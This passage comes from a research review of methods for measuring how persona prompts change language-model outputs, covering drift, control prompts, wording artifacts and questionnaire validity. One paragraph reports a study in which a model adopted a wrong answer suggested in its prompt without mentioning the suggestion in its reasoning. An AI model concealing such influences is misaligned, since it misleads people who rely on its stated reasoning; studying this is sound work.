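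To measure total effects, researchers let the model write freely under each prompt and compare the two sets of texts. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, do this with software that looks for words and phrases systematically more common in one set. They found that changing a doctor's surname in a story prompt strongly changed the proportion of male and female doctors in the stories. This approach requires many samples. In a test where the doctors were 80% male in one set and 50% male in the other, the two data-mining methods that found the difference needed 50 stories per set and failed with 10, although simple word counting succeeded with 10.

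*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches on longer texts. Six language models played the characters in 40 stories, starting partway through each plot. At 3,846 decision points, the researchers kept the story so far, removed the character's persona and asked the model to choose again. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line. Among characters who passed a check that their persona was still present, the persona led to a fitting action with a different rating from the choice made without it in only 7–18% of cases, depending on the model. At about three-quarters of the decision points, the model's choice without the persona still fit the persona.

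These figures measure direct effects and probably understate what the personas did, because the model without the persona could still read scenes in which the character had acted with it. The researchers also ran all 40 stories with GPT-5.5 and no personas from the start. At first the model inferred the characters from the world and the scenes already played, but its behaviour matched the missing personas less and less as the story grew. The five-step scale also ignores changes in wording. But a model run twice with the same persona will sometimes make different choices, which inflates the count.

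### Scaling the difference: Context Steering

Researchers can use the difference between the two runs to change the text as well as to measure it. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run a model with and without a context such as "I am a toddler", then adjust the logit of every candidate token before sampling:

$$u_\lambda = u_c + \lambda\,(u_c - u_0)$$

Here $u_c$ is the token's logit with the context and $u_0$ is its logit without it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 keeps the prompt's normal effect, −1 removes that effect, and positive values exaggerate it. In the party example, the persona shifts the log-odds of opening with "No" by 2.20. If there were only one alternative to "No", each unit of $\lambda$ would add another 2.20 to the log-odds, raising the probability of "No" from 0.50 at $\lambda$ = 0 to 0.90 at $\lambda$ = 1 and 0.99 at $\lambda$ = 2. Values of $\lambda$ of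 4 or more typically cause numerical problems.

The paper also expresses the method in probabilities, multiplying the neutral probability by the ratio of the two probabilities, raised to the power $\lambda$. The rule for logits implies an exponent of $1+\lambda$ instead. With the printed exponent, setting $\lambda = 0$ would remove the context's effect altogether.

He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate film descriptions that Llama-2-7B-chat had written for users with a stated favourite genre. Ratings for personalisation rose with $\lambda$ (rank correlation 0.67). When a comedy fan asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, the model sensibly wrote at a moderate setting that the film isn't a comedy, but at a high setting it discussed the film's humorous exchanges and Jared Leto's "campy" delivery. The difference between the runs with and without the context therefore reflects an influence that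 readers can recognise.

This measurement also captures the context's side effects. "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes science a more likely topic whatever the user's level, so He and colleagues recommend subtracting a run with the opposite statement to isolate proficiency. They also found that a negative $\lambda$ has a less noticeable effect than a positive one. Reversing the shift from "low proficiency" is therefore not a reliable way to get "high proficiency".

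### Persona drift in long conversations

A persona prompt usually comes at the start of a conversation, and its effect may weaken as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. At every round they swapped the latest message for a test question and scored the answer automatically. For the prompt "Always reply in French", for example, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the models gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's. Only some of the 100 prompts described a character, while others set a language, an answer format or facts to remember.

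Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism caused the drift. In Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model than the one that drifted, they tracked how much attention went to the system prompt in 12 conversations. In the plot for one attention head, the share drops sharply between turns and stays almost flat within each turn. This shows only that attention fell in one model while behaviour drifted in another. They also found that artificially increasing attention to the prompt kept models closer to it, with less loss of performance than two other remedies. But extra attention might reduce drift even if fading attention didn't cause it. The literature review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still lists attention decay as a hypothesis.

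Newer models drift too, at least in some settings. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played fictional characters such as HAL 9000, and the user's turns were prepared questions, so a second model's persona could not interfere. The models' knowledge, style and consistency in character all declined, and their Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona. The decline was steeper when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. Context limits can't explain the decline, because even the longest conversations fitted well within the models' context windows.

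*ANIMASK* found no such decline in its six 2026 models. Interviews with the characters at five points in each story gave average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, with a median change of zero. Better models may partly explain this, but the task was also easier because each character had a detailed profile, every scene gave it a reason to stay in character, and the stories were shorter, with a median of 18 rounds. Despite the high averages, between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model, did not pass the check for a present persona.

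Subject matter affects the default persona in a similar way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three models in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual Assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness.

Drift does not always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured the KL divergence of several models from GPT-4.1, which was reminded of the original goal, and found that it levelled off at about 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of that gap may reflect how different the Llama models are from GPT-4.1, and the task involved conflicting instructions, not personalities. Comparing the same model with and without its persona would separate the persona's effect from differences between models.

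If the per-token log-ratios shrink towards zero by round 50 of a long conversation, the persona may have faded, or the character's 49 earlier replies may convey the persona so well that the prompt has no further effect. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the replies with those from a second conversation held without the persona from the start. If the persona has faded, the replies in the two conversations will have become alike.

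### Models that reason before answering

A persona can affect a reasoning model's answer entirely by changing the train of thought before it. Suppose a model always concludes either that a party would be fun or that it would be draining. With or without a shy persona, it answers "Yes" with probability 0.99 after the first conclusion and 0.01 after the second. It reaches the first conclusion 60% of the time without the persona and 20% with it, so the persona lowers the overall probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.21. But the log-ratio of the answer token is zero for any given train of thought.

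*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines such an overall distribution of answers for every point in the reasoning, writing $p_k$ for the one after the first $k$ tokens. The persona's total effect on the answer is the difference between $p_0$, the distribution before any reasoning, with the persona and without it. Statisticians split such an effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the reasoning $r$:

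$$\text{direct} = \sum_r P_0(r)\,[P_1(\text{Yes} \mid r) - P_0(\text{Yes} \mid r)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \sum_r [P_1(r) - P_0(r)]\,P_0(\text{Yes} \mid r)$$

The subscripts 1 and 0 again stand for the model with and without the persona. In the example the direct part is zero.

Real models sometimes come close to this extreme. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked two versions of a Qwen vision-language model 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In the version that answers immediately, uncertainty in the answer token predicted which "yes" answers were wrong with a score of 0.899, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the version that reasons first, the score was 0.492, though uncertainty in the reasoning text still scored 0.647. But GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model from another developer, kept a score of 0.716 for its answer token, so the loss depends on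 how developers train the model. The comparison rests on few errors (34 for the reasoning Qwen model) and did not involve personas.

Near-certain answers can have other causes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that in 57 of 100 combinations of persona and opinion question, a model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same likelihood ratings in each of 30 samples, but it seems to have skipped reasoning on most of the questions.

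Prompts vary in how much of their influence passes through the model's reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) studied hints that point a model to a particular answer, and estimated both their direct effect and their indirect effect through the reasoning. The indirect effect was larger in several cases. When the hint was placed in metadata, however, the direct effect was usually larger, and in Qwen-3-32B the reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

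Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured where in a model's reasoning the influence of a misleading suggestion appears. They took 40 chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter model had adopted a wrong answer suggested in the prompt without mentioning the suggestion. They cut each one off at regular intervals, attached the text before the cut to the same question without the suggestion, and sampled 30 answers at each cut. Any remaining influence towards the wrong answer had to come from the transplanted reasoning. When the suggestion was a false medical claim, the wrong answer reached a probability of 0.5 about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the suggestion simply asserted the answer, it reached that level almost three-quarters of the way through, though some of that delay may just reflect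 when the model normally settles on an answer.

The same procedure would work for a persona. A researcher would start the model's reasoning with "You are shy" in the prompt, move that reasoning to a prompt without those words, and check whether the model still declines the invitation. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) offers some evidence that it might. The paper counted types of sentence in models' reasoning about harmful requests, such as recognising harm or recalling a policy, and reports that personas changed the counts. It used keyword matching, so the changes may partly reflect different vocabulary.

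Skipping the reasoning takes less compute. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) gives reasoning models an empty block in place of their reasoning and reads the first answer token after it. Comparing the persona's effect on that token with its effect on $p_0$ would give only a rough idea of how much the reasoning contributes, because a model trained to reason before answering may behave unusually when it can't.

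## Separating the personality from the wording of the prompt

A personality prompt can shift an answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the personality, so researchers compare it with control prompts. A shift is evidence that the personality had an effect only if it is larger than the shift irrelevant text produces and remains when researchers reword the personality description.

### Filler of the same length

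The simplest control replaces the persona with unrelated text of about the same length. In *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), ten models wrote descriptions of themselves. Each description then served as the system prompt for a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, which made 110 forced choices. A score of 1 meant that the choice probabilities matched the model's original ones on every question. Two runs of the same model without a description scored 0.979 on average, and adding the model's own description lowered this to 0.918. This drop was only modestly larger than the drop from unrelated prose of the same nominal length, so it is weak evidence of a persona effect.

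Self-descriptions changed other models' choices, but on average brought them no closer to the choices of the model that wrote the description. By contrast, when one model had answered under an explicit statement of preferences, giving the same statement to another model raised the similarity between them by 0.198. A control therefore needs to compare the direction of a shift as well as its size.

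*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) describes a placebo test on a simulated financial agent powered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. At every step, the researchers repeated either the agent's persona instructions or a legal notice of the same length, in the same position. The notice caused a small but detectable change (p = 0.041). The persona instructions caused changes about ten times as large, in directions that fitted each persona. The test used only three personas, with five runs of each.

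The choice of filler can affect the results. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) replaced the content words in its personas with invented ones. Some of these turned up in the answers ("shield from nasnorn rain") and inflated the measures of how much the answers differed. In *PsyAgent* (2026), the control prompt matched the original length almost exactly, at about 514 tokens, but its mismatched content may have contradicted the rest of the prompt. Ordinary irrelevant sentences are safer, and it's best to use several because each will have some effect of its own.

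### Swapping a single word

A control that changes only one word is tighter than filler, which differs from a persona in nearly every word. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model treats a message differently when the chat format marks it as the model's own and not the user's. They put the same neutral text in both places and measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions at each position in the text. They used the one-word control to judge whether this divergence was large.

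The yardstick was the effect of changing one ordinary word in the sentence before the text, for example from "The following is the hospital's record:" to "The following is the school's record:", while the text stayed in the user's message. The effect was measured as the median over 32 pairs of words, including times, feelings and occupations. In the seven models that could recognise their own messages, the word swap produced a median of 8% as much divergence as changing the speaker from the user to the model. In the twelve models that neither recognised their own messages nor marked them internally, it produced 81% as much, so changing the speaker had only a little more effect than changing one ordinary word.

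The same control would work for a personality prompt. A researcher could measure the divergence between "You are shy" and "You are tall", then divide it by the median divergence between pairs such as "tall" and "left-handed". A ratio near 1 would mean that "shy" has no more effect than an irrelevant adjective. This comparison is only useful if the words in the control pairs are irrelevant to the question. For example, changing "Monday" to "Friday" might greatly affect an answer about parties. One-word pairs also suit experiments that copy activations from one run to another, because the remaining words line up.

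### Paraphrases, names and formats

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. For every model and dataset, results varied more between the personas than between the paraphrases. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.6 percentage points between its best and worst personas.

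Trying 162 personas makes a large gap between the extremes more likely. The paraphrases also all stay close to the Assistant character that the models play by default, so behaviour may change little between them. A harder test would paraphrase every persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models refused questions at very different rates under personas with equivalent meanings, which suggests that such a test matters.

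Lutz and colleagues varied the form of demographic prompts. They took three ways of assigning a role from a review of 47 papers: direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman"), the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and a short interview in which the persona states its identity. They combined each of these with three ways of signalling the identity: a title and surname, a plain description, or a description with category labels ("a person of gender 'female'"). They tested all nine combinations on five open models, with two phrasings of each.

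The prompt's format sometimes had a large effect. When Gemma-3-27B described itself as a Hispanic persona, 36.5% of its descriptions were not in English if the prompt addressed the model directly and described the persona plainly. The third-person version raised this to 69.5%. The share fell to zero when the prompt used an interview format or replaced the description with a surname. Survey answers changed much less. In OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to human opinion, the average distance from real answers was 0.14 with direct address and 0.12 in an interview with a stated identity.

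Lutz and colleagues counted words that were unusually common in one group's self-descriptions and measured how unevenly these words were spread across groups. Names and the interview format significantly reduced the unevenness in all five models, but lightly rewording the prompt had no significant effect in any of them.

Names are a useful control because they can indicate a demographic group without stating its label. If "Ms. Hernandez" and "a Hispanic woman" produce the same shift, the word "Hispanic" is not solely responsible. But names also have other associations. For example, some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French and placed a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" in Paris. The nearest equivalent for a personality trait is to describe behaviour without naming the trait, as in "You wait for other people to start a conversation".

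Rewording a prompt often changes the size of an effect but not its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice that models wrote while playing a speaker of another language with advice written in that language. For 14 of 17 text features, the difference had the same direction under three wordings of the persona, and the three exceptions were not statistically significant.

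Two wordings of a prompt can also give similar results overall but differ in their individual effects. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much training had amplified the effect of each persona attribute, first with one wording and then with another. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average amplification. The general increase carried over to the new wording much better than the differences between attributes did.

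The wording around a persona can matter more than the wording of the persona itself. *Persona Non Grata* tests five open models with 41 personas on multiple-choice questions about subjects from history to social norms. The researchers combined four persona formats, four task formats and three temperatures into 48 settings. Changing the task format generally caused the most instability, and changing the temperature caused the least. On average, a persona's accuracy differed between two settings by 1 percentage point in Qwen2.5-7B and 6.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best and worst personas also changed between a stable setting and an unstable one. However, some task formats changed more than the wording because they asked for an explanation, and the questions tested knowledge and social judgement, not personality.

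### The order of answers and questions

Some models' choices depend more on an option's position than on its content. Llama-3.1-8B, which Babu and colleagues excluded from their main tests for this reason, changed its choice 78% of the time when they swapped the two options. Let $z$ be the log-odds of "Yes" due to its content, and $b$ the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds. The measured log-odds of "Yes" are then $z+b$ when it comes first and $z-b$ when it comes second, so averaging them removes the effect of position and leaves $z$.

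A persona can change $b$ as well as $z$. Suppose that "You are shy" lowers the log-odds of "Yes" by 1 when "Yes" is the first option and raises them by 1 when it is the second. Testing only one order would show a clear shift, but the average shift across both orders is zero. The persona has made the model favour the second option without changing its answer about parties. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the answers, their main finding for OLMo-3 remained significant.

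The order of the questions in a questionnaire can also change a model's answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire and a test of darker traits, each in 250 random orders, to models ranging from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0, so sampling added little or no variation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

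Question order can only matter if the earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. Keeping them made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger ones. The researchers also tested 100 paraphrases of each question. The larger models were the only group in which paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than reordering, and four models is a small sample to generalise from.

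Detailed personas had mixed effects on stability. A Buddhist monk persona's answers varied less than the default Assistant's, while those of a persona with schizophrenia varied more. The schizophrenia persona and the other clinical persona also raised scores on undesirable traits and lowered scores on desirable ones. With a standard deviation of 0.3 on one question, a one-point shift in a whole trait would still be detectable, but a small difference between two personas tested in one order each could easily be due to that variation.

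Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal whether its wording affects the answer. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and condition received exactly the same score in all 50 runs. Those scores were repeatable under the prompts used, but they might change if the prompts were reworded.

### Unrelated personas and unrelated questions

"You are tidy" and "You are shy" both address the model and give it a character, but tidiness has no obvious bearing on parties. If both prompts lower the probability of "Yes" by the same amount, shyness is probably not the reason.

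Few personas are completely unrelated to a question, however. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) scored five models on characteristics that the assigned personas did not mention. They measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 when a model always shows the same side of a trait and 1 when it is evenly split or shows neither side clearly. In Llama-3.3-70B, personality traits had an entropy of 0.16 under occupational personas and 0.27 under personas that named the traits. Part of this consistency came from stereotypes about occupations and part from the model's default character. Researchers should therefore use several unrelated personas and compare each with the neutral baseline.

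The reverse control keeps the persona and changes the question. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched a simulated user between seeking and avoiding risk, then asked the model to choose a phone case in "vivid tangerine" or "muted pewter". They ran 477 test cases on this pair of attributes and one other pair, with five open models. Even when the prompt said the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the choice probabilities moved by more than 0.15 in 38–76% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a preference, the probabilities moved that much in at most 3.6% of cases.

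When the choice shifted both with and without the statement of neutrality, it shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. The models seem to associate risk-taking with vivid colours. Such a shift comes from the meaning of the persona, but it confounds an experiment meant to isolate the effect of risk preference.

### A worked design: three personas, three wordings

A researcher can pair each of several personas with each of several sentence templates to measure how much of the variation comes from the persona and how much from the wording. The table gives invented log-odds of "Yes" to the party question, averaged over both answer orders. Without a persona, the log-odds are 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60.

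| Persona | "You are …" | "You are a … person" | "Friends call you …" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shy | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| tidy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| outgoing | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The unrelated persona, "tidy", stays close to the baseline. "Shy" scores below "tidy" in all three templates, by 1.7, 1.7 and 1.1, so its effect persists when the prompt is reworded. The third template raises the scores of all the personas, perhaps because it mentions friends.

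Each value is the sum of four parts:

$$z_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average (0.5), $a_i$ is how far persona $i$'s average lies from it, $b_j$ is the same for template $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains for that particular combination. Because the design is balanced, the squared deviations from the overall average split exactly:

$$\sum_{i,j}(z_{ij}-\mu)^2 = 3\sum_i a_i^2 + 3\sum_j b_j^2 + \sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2$$

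Of the total variation of 14.70, the persona accounts for 13.50 (92%), the template for 0.96 (6.5%) and particular combinations of persona and template for 0.24 (1.6%).

These raw shares can be misleading in a small design. Even if the nine values were independent random numbers, differences between the three row averages would account for an average of a quarter of the variation. The usual correction divides each sum by its degrees of freedom (2, 2 and 4), giving 6.75, 0.48 and 0.06. The estimated variance is then (6.75 − 0.06)/3 = 2.23 for the persona, (0.48 − 0.06)/3 = 0.14 for the template and 0.06 for the combinations. The corrected shares are 92%, 6% and 2%, almost the same as before because the invented persona effect is so strong.

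The shares also depend on which personas the researcher chooses. Dropping "outgoing" would lower the persona's raw share from 92% to 84%. If each persona has its own paraphrases instead of shared templates, there is no common template effect to estimate, so the researcher compares differences between personas with differences among each persona's wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) shows that this kind of split, applied to test questions and their rewordings, is equivalent to a standard analysis of variance.

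Results vary widely between real studies. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports average scores on an ADHD questionnaire for personas with low, moderate and high symptom levels, each under three prompt designs. By this calculation, symptom level accounts for 98% of the variation among those nine averages. The moderate persona's average still ranged from 15.1 to 21.1 depending on the wording, while the low persona's stayed below 2 and the high persona's above 28.

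Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, found that the wording had much more influence. They crossed five personas with five versions each of the persona wording, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols, and ran the resulting 3,125 prompts per item on 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They read the answer probabilities and measured the distance between each pair of distributions. With the persona fixed, the distributions for two prompts meant to be equivalent were on average half a step to a full step apart on the five-point Big Five scale.

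They then calculated the share of the explained variation that came from wording:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{variation explained by the four kinds of wording}}{\text{variation explained by wording} + \text{variation explained by persona}}$$

Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, this share exceeded 50% for some items. In most models, changes to the instructions and answer symbols shifted the distributions more than paraphrases of the persona or the item did.

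The two results are compatible. The ADHD personas contain direct descriptions of what the questionnaire measures, while Schwager and colleagues used everyday biographies, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which give little information about many Big Five items. They also read the probabilities at the first answer position, a method that other researchers have found unstable when the answer format changes. A high artifact share is therefore a reason for caution about a particular combination of personas, questionnaire, model and readout, not about personality prompts in general.

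The choice of model to write the paraphrases can also affect the results. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Another model then gave probabilities for three possible remedies. Style effects that appeared with both rewriters accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in these probabilities between versions of the same complaint. Much of the rest depended on which model had done the rewriting and on the particular paraphrase. With a single rewriter, Priest could not have separated the effect of the persona from the effect of that model's way of writing it. These personas were writing styles rather than system prompts, but the same limitation applies to any study that uses a single language model to write its paraphrases.

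### Is the wording part of the persona?

One objection to all these controls is that a persona does not exist apart from its wording. "Shy", "reserved" and "timid" suggest slightly different people, and the wording is the model's only information about the persona. Schwager and colleagues note that the prompt is both the measuring instrument and, together with the model's weights, the respondent. On this view, a paraphrase that changes the answers may have changed the persona rather than introduced a measurement error.

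The objection holds for some paraphrases. *The Unsampled Truth* includes a rewording that omits the 28-year-old's name and age and changes her habit of putting off financial reviews into "financial struggles" and "economic pressure". A model that answers differently after this change may be responding sensibly.

Much of the variation can't be part of any personality. Changing the answer options from 1–5 to a–e doesn't make anyone more or less shy. In the worked design, "Friends call you" raises the average log-odds by 0.4 across shy, tidy and outgoing personas, so this common shift can't be part of shyness. Only the remaining 2%, which is specific to particular combinations, could reflect differences in what the descriptions mean.

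When it is unclear whether paraphrases are equivalent, researchers can decide before they see any results, for example by asking people whether two descriptions fit the same person. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the underlying assumption that all the prompt variants must measure the same thing. If people judge "shy", "timid" and "bashful" to be equivalent but only "shy" lowers the probability of "Yes", the experiment has found an effect of the word "shy" rather than of the trait.

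## Whether changed answers about oneself mean changed behaviour

A model that answers "No" to "Do you enjoy large parties?" has only described itself. The third premise is that a model which calls itself shy will also behave differently, for example by advising a lonely user to phone an old friend rather than join a club. Psychologists can often infer people's behaviour from their questionnaire scores because research has linked the two. A language model might have learned how shy people describe themselves without connecting those descriptions to the advice shy people give.

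Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared how eight open models rated themselves on questionnaires with the probability each model assigned to prepared replies to real users' questions. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families and had between 4 and 235 billion parameters.

### Profiles from prepared replies

Song and colleagues tested the models with a long and a short questionnaire on the Big Five traits, and a long and a short one on ten basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. The values questionnaires describe a person and ask how much the respondent is like them. The researchers averaged each model's ratings over both orders of the answer options.

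The prepared replies come from *Value Portrait*, for which Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, making 520 pairs of question and reply. The 681 participants filled in short questionnaires about their own values and traits, and about 46 of them rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts. Song and colleagues counted a reply as expressing a trait if people who scored higher on that trait tended to give the reply higher ratings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30.

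For example, one user wanted alternatives to impulse spending when bored. A reply suggesting urban exploration, photography challenges or geocaching appealed more to extraverts (correlation 0.33) and to people who value pleasure (0.35), so it counts towards extraversion and hedonism. This method avoids asking annotators to guess which value a text expresses. When *Value Portrait* checked 20 items from each of two earlier datasets, the annotators' labels agreed with people's own scores for only one item in one dataset and two in the other.

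Song and colleagues then gave each value or trait $c$ a score based on the log-probabilities of its replies:

$$L_c(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(a_j \mid x), \qquad \text{score}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_c(x_i)$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the replies to question $x$ that express $c$, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the user questions with at least one such reply. The first formula averages over the replies to a question, and the second averages over the questions. The scores rank the ten values and the five traits by how readily the model would produce the replies linked to them, and this ranking is the model's generation-probability profile.

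The table gives the rank correlation between profiles, averaged over the eight models. A correlation of 1 means the two profiles have the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Prepared replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Prepared replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

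The value rankings from the two questionnaires were similar to each other but matched the rankings from the replies poorly. The gap was smaller on a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking (agreement was 0.89–0.91 between questionnaires and 0.69–0.81 between questionnaires and replies). The rankings therefore agreed better on a model's highest-ranked values than on the full order. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the long questionnaire.

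Individual models varied widely. For values, the correlation between the replies and the long questionnaire was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B and −0.08 for Qwen3-30B. For traits, Gemma3-27B's replies had a correlation of −0.50 with the long questionnaire and −0.80 with the short one. But with only five traits, swapping the highest and lowest is enough to turn a perfect correlation into −0.6, so the averages are better evidence than any one model's result.

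Low agreement would mean little if the questionnaires and the prepared replies also measured unrelated things in people. To check this, Song and colleagues linked replies to values and traits using four-fifths of the human participants, then tested the links on the rest. Those remaining people gave higher ratings to replies that suited their questionnaire profiles (p = 0.001 for both values and traits). So the two are linked in people, though the p-values don't measure how strongly.

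### Questions that reveal what they measure

Researchers have often treated consistent questionnaire answers as a sign that a model has a stable disposition. For example, a model that agrees it is forgiving usually also agrees that it is considerate. One measure of this consistency is the share of the variation in item scores that the underlying value or trait explains. On the long questionnaires, this share averaged 0.53 for values and 0.49 for traits, compared with 0.23 and 0.09 expected by chance. For the prepared replies, it averaged 0.04 for values, the same as chance, and was no better than chance for traits.

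Song and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising what each question measures. For example, it is easy to tell that "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" measures agreeableness. They showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is lowered by both missed matches and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the prepared replies.

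They also rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make the trait or value less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who "keeps a conversation going" after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by traits fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it fell in all eight models. The share explained by values fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with drops in five models, but this overall decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

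Obvious wording therefore explains a good part of the consistency on the Big Five questionnaire. It may explain the rest too, because the models still recognised the rewritten trait items fairly often (F1 of 0.68, down from 0.85). But people can also tell that "forgiving" is about forgiveness, and their answers still predict something about them. Recognising an item could let a model answer consistently without having the matching disposition, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one.

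Part of the effect seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In four pairs of models from before and after this training, the share explained by values rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original items and stayed at 0.45 on the rewritten ones. The difference had the same direction in all four pairs, which gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible in a one-sided sign test with four pairs. Training also raised the models' self-ratings on prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding reply scores in only seven.

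The contrast between 0.83 and 0.09 probably exaggerates the difference in how recognisable the items are, because the labels on the replies are noisy. *Value Portrait* tested 7,800 correlations between replies and values or traits, and 836 passed its thresholds. At a 5% significance level, up to about 390 could have passed by chance. Some labels also look odd, such as the achievement and power labels on advice that a lonely person contact family, old friends or colleagues. People who rated this advice highly also tended to be less agreeable. A model that does not associate the advice with power is not clearly wrong.

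The noise also affects the comparison of consistency. When Song and colleagues scored the same replies using ratings from people whose data had not helped to set the labels, values explained only 0.084 of the variation, compared with 0.023 by chance. The 0.084 is a fairer standard for the models than the 0.53 from the questionnaire. The models still fall short of 0.084, but by much less than they fall short of 0.53.

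### Opposite personas, similar shifts

The study then had seven of the models answer as a man or a woman, a person aged 20–39 or over 80, someone right-wing or left-wing, and someone with or without a university education. Song and colleagues measured how far each persona moved the model's ten values from where they were without a persona. They compared these shifts with the differences between the same groups in European Social Survey data from 37,398 people.

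Eight personas and ten values give 80 shifts. On the long questionnaire, 62 matched the direction of the human difference, and on the short one 55 did. In the generation probabilities, 40 did, the number expected by chance. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, averaged 0.60 for the long questionnaire, 0.47 for the short one and −0.03 for the generation probabilities. Even the questionnaires were unreliable for some groups. On the long one, the similarity was 0.95 for young adults but only 0.06 for women and 0.10 for university graduates.

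The personas did still change the generation probabilities. Song and colleagues divided the average size of the shifts by the spread of the ten values in the original profile. The result was 0.37 for the replies, compared with 0.67 and 0.71 for the questionnaires and 0.20 for the human groups. By this measure, the personas shifted the reply profiles almost twice as far as real group differences shift human profiles, but the directions of the shifts did not match those in humans.

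Similarity to human differences was negative for the male (−0.59) and right-wing (−0.69) personas but positive for the female (0.62) and left-wing (0.65) ones. Song and colleagues interpret this as incoherence. A simpler explanation, suggested by the shifts in their appendix, is that opposite personas moved the models in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the shifts in each pair works out at 0.92 for gender, 0.93 for politics, 0.89 for education and 0.86 for age. Under all eight personas, benevolence, universalism and self-direction rose relative to the other values, while achievement, power, stimulation and tradition fell.

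Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a shift common to both personas must be in the same direction as one group's difference and opposite to the other's. On the long questionnaire, by contrast, the left-wing and right-wing personas moved the values in opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.84.

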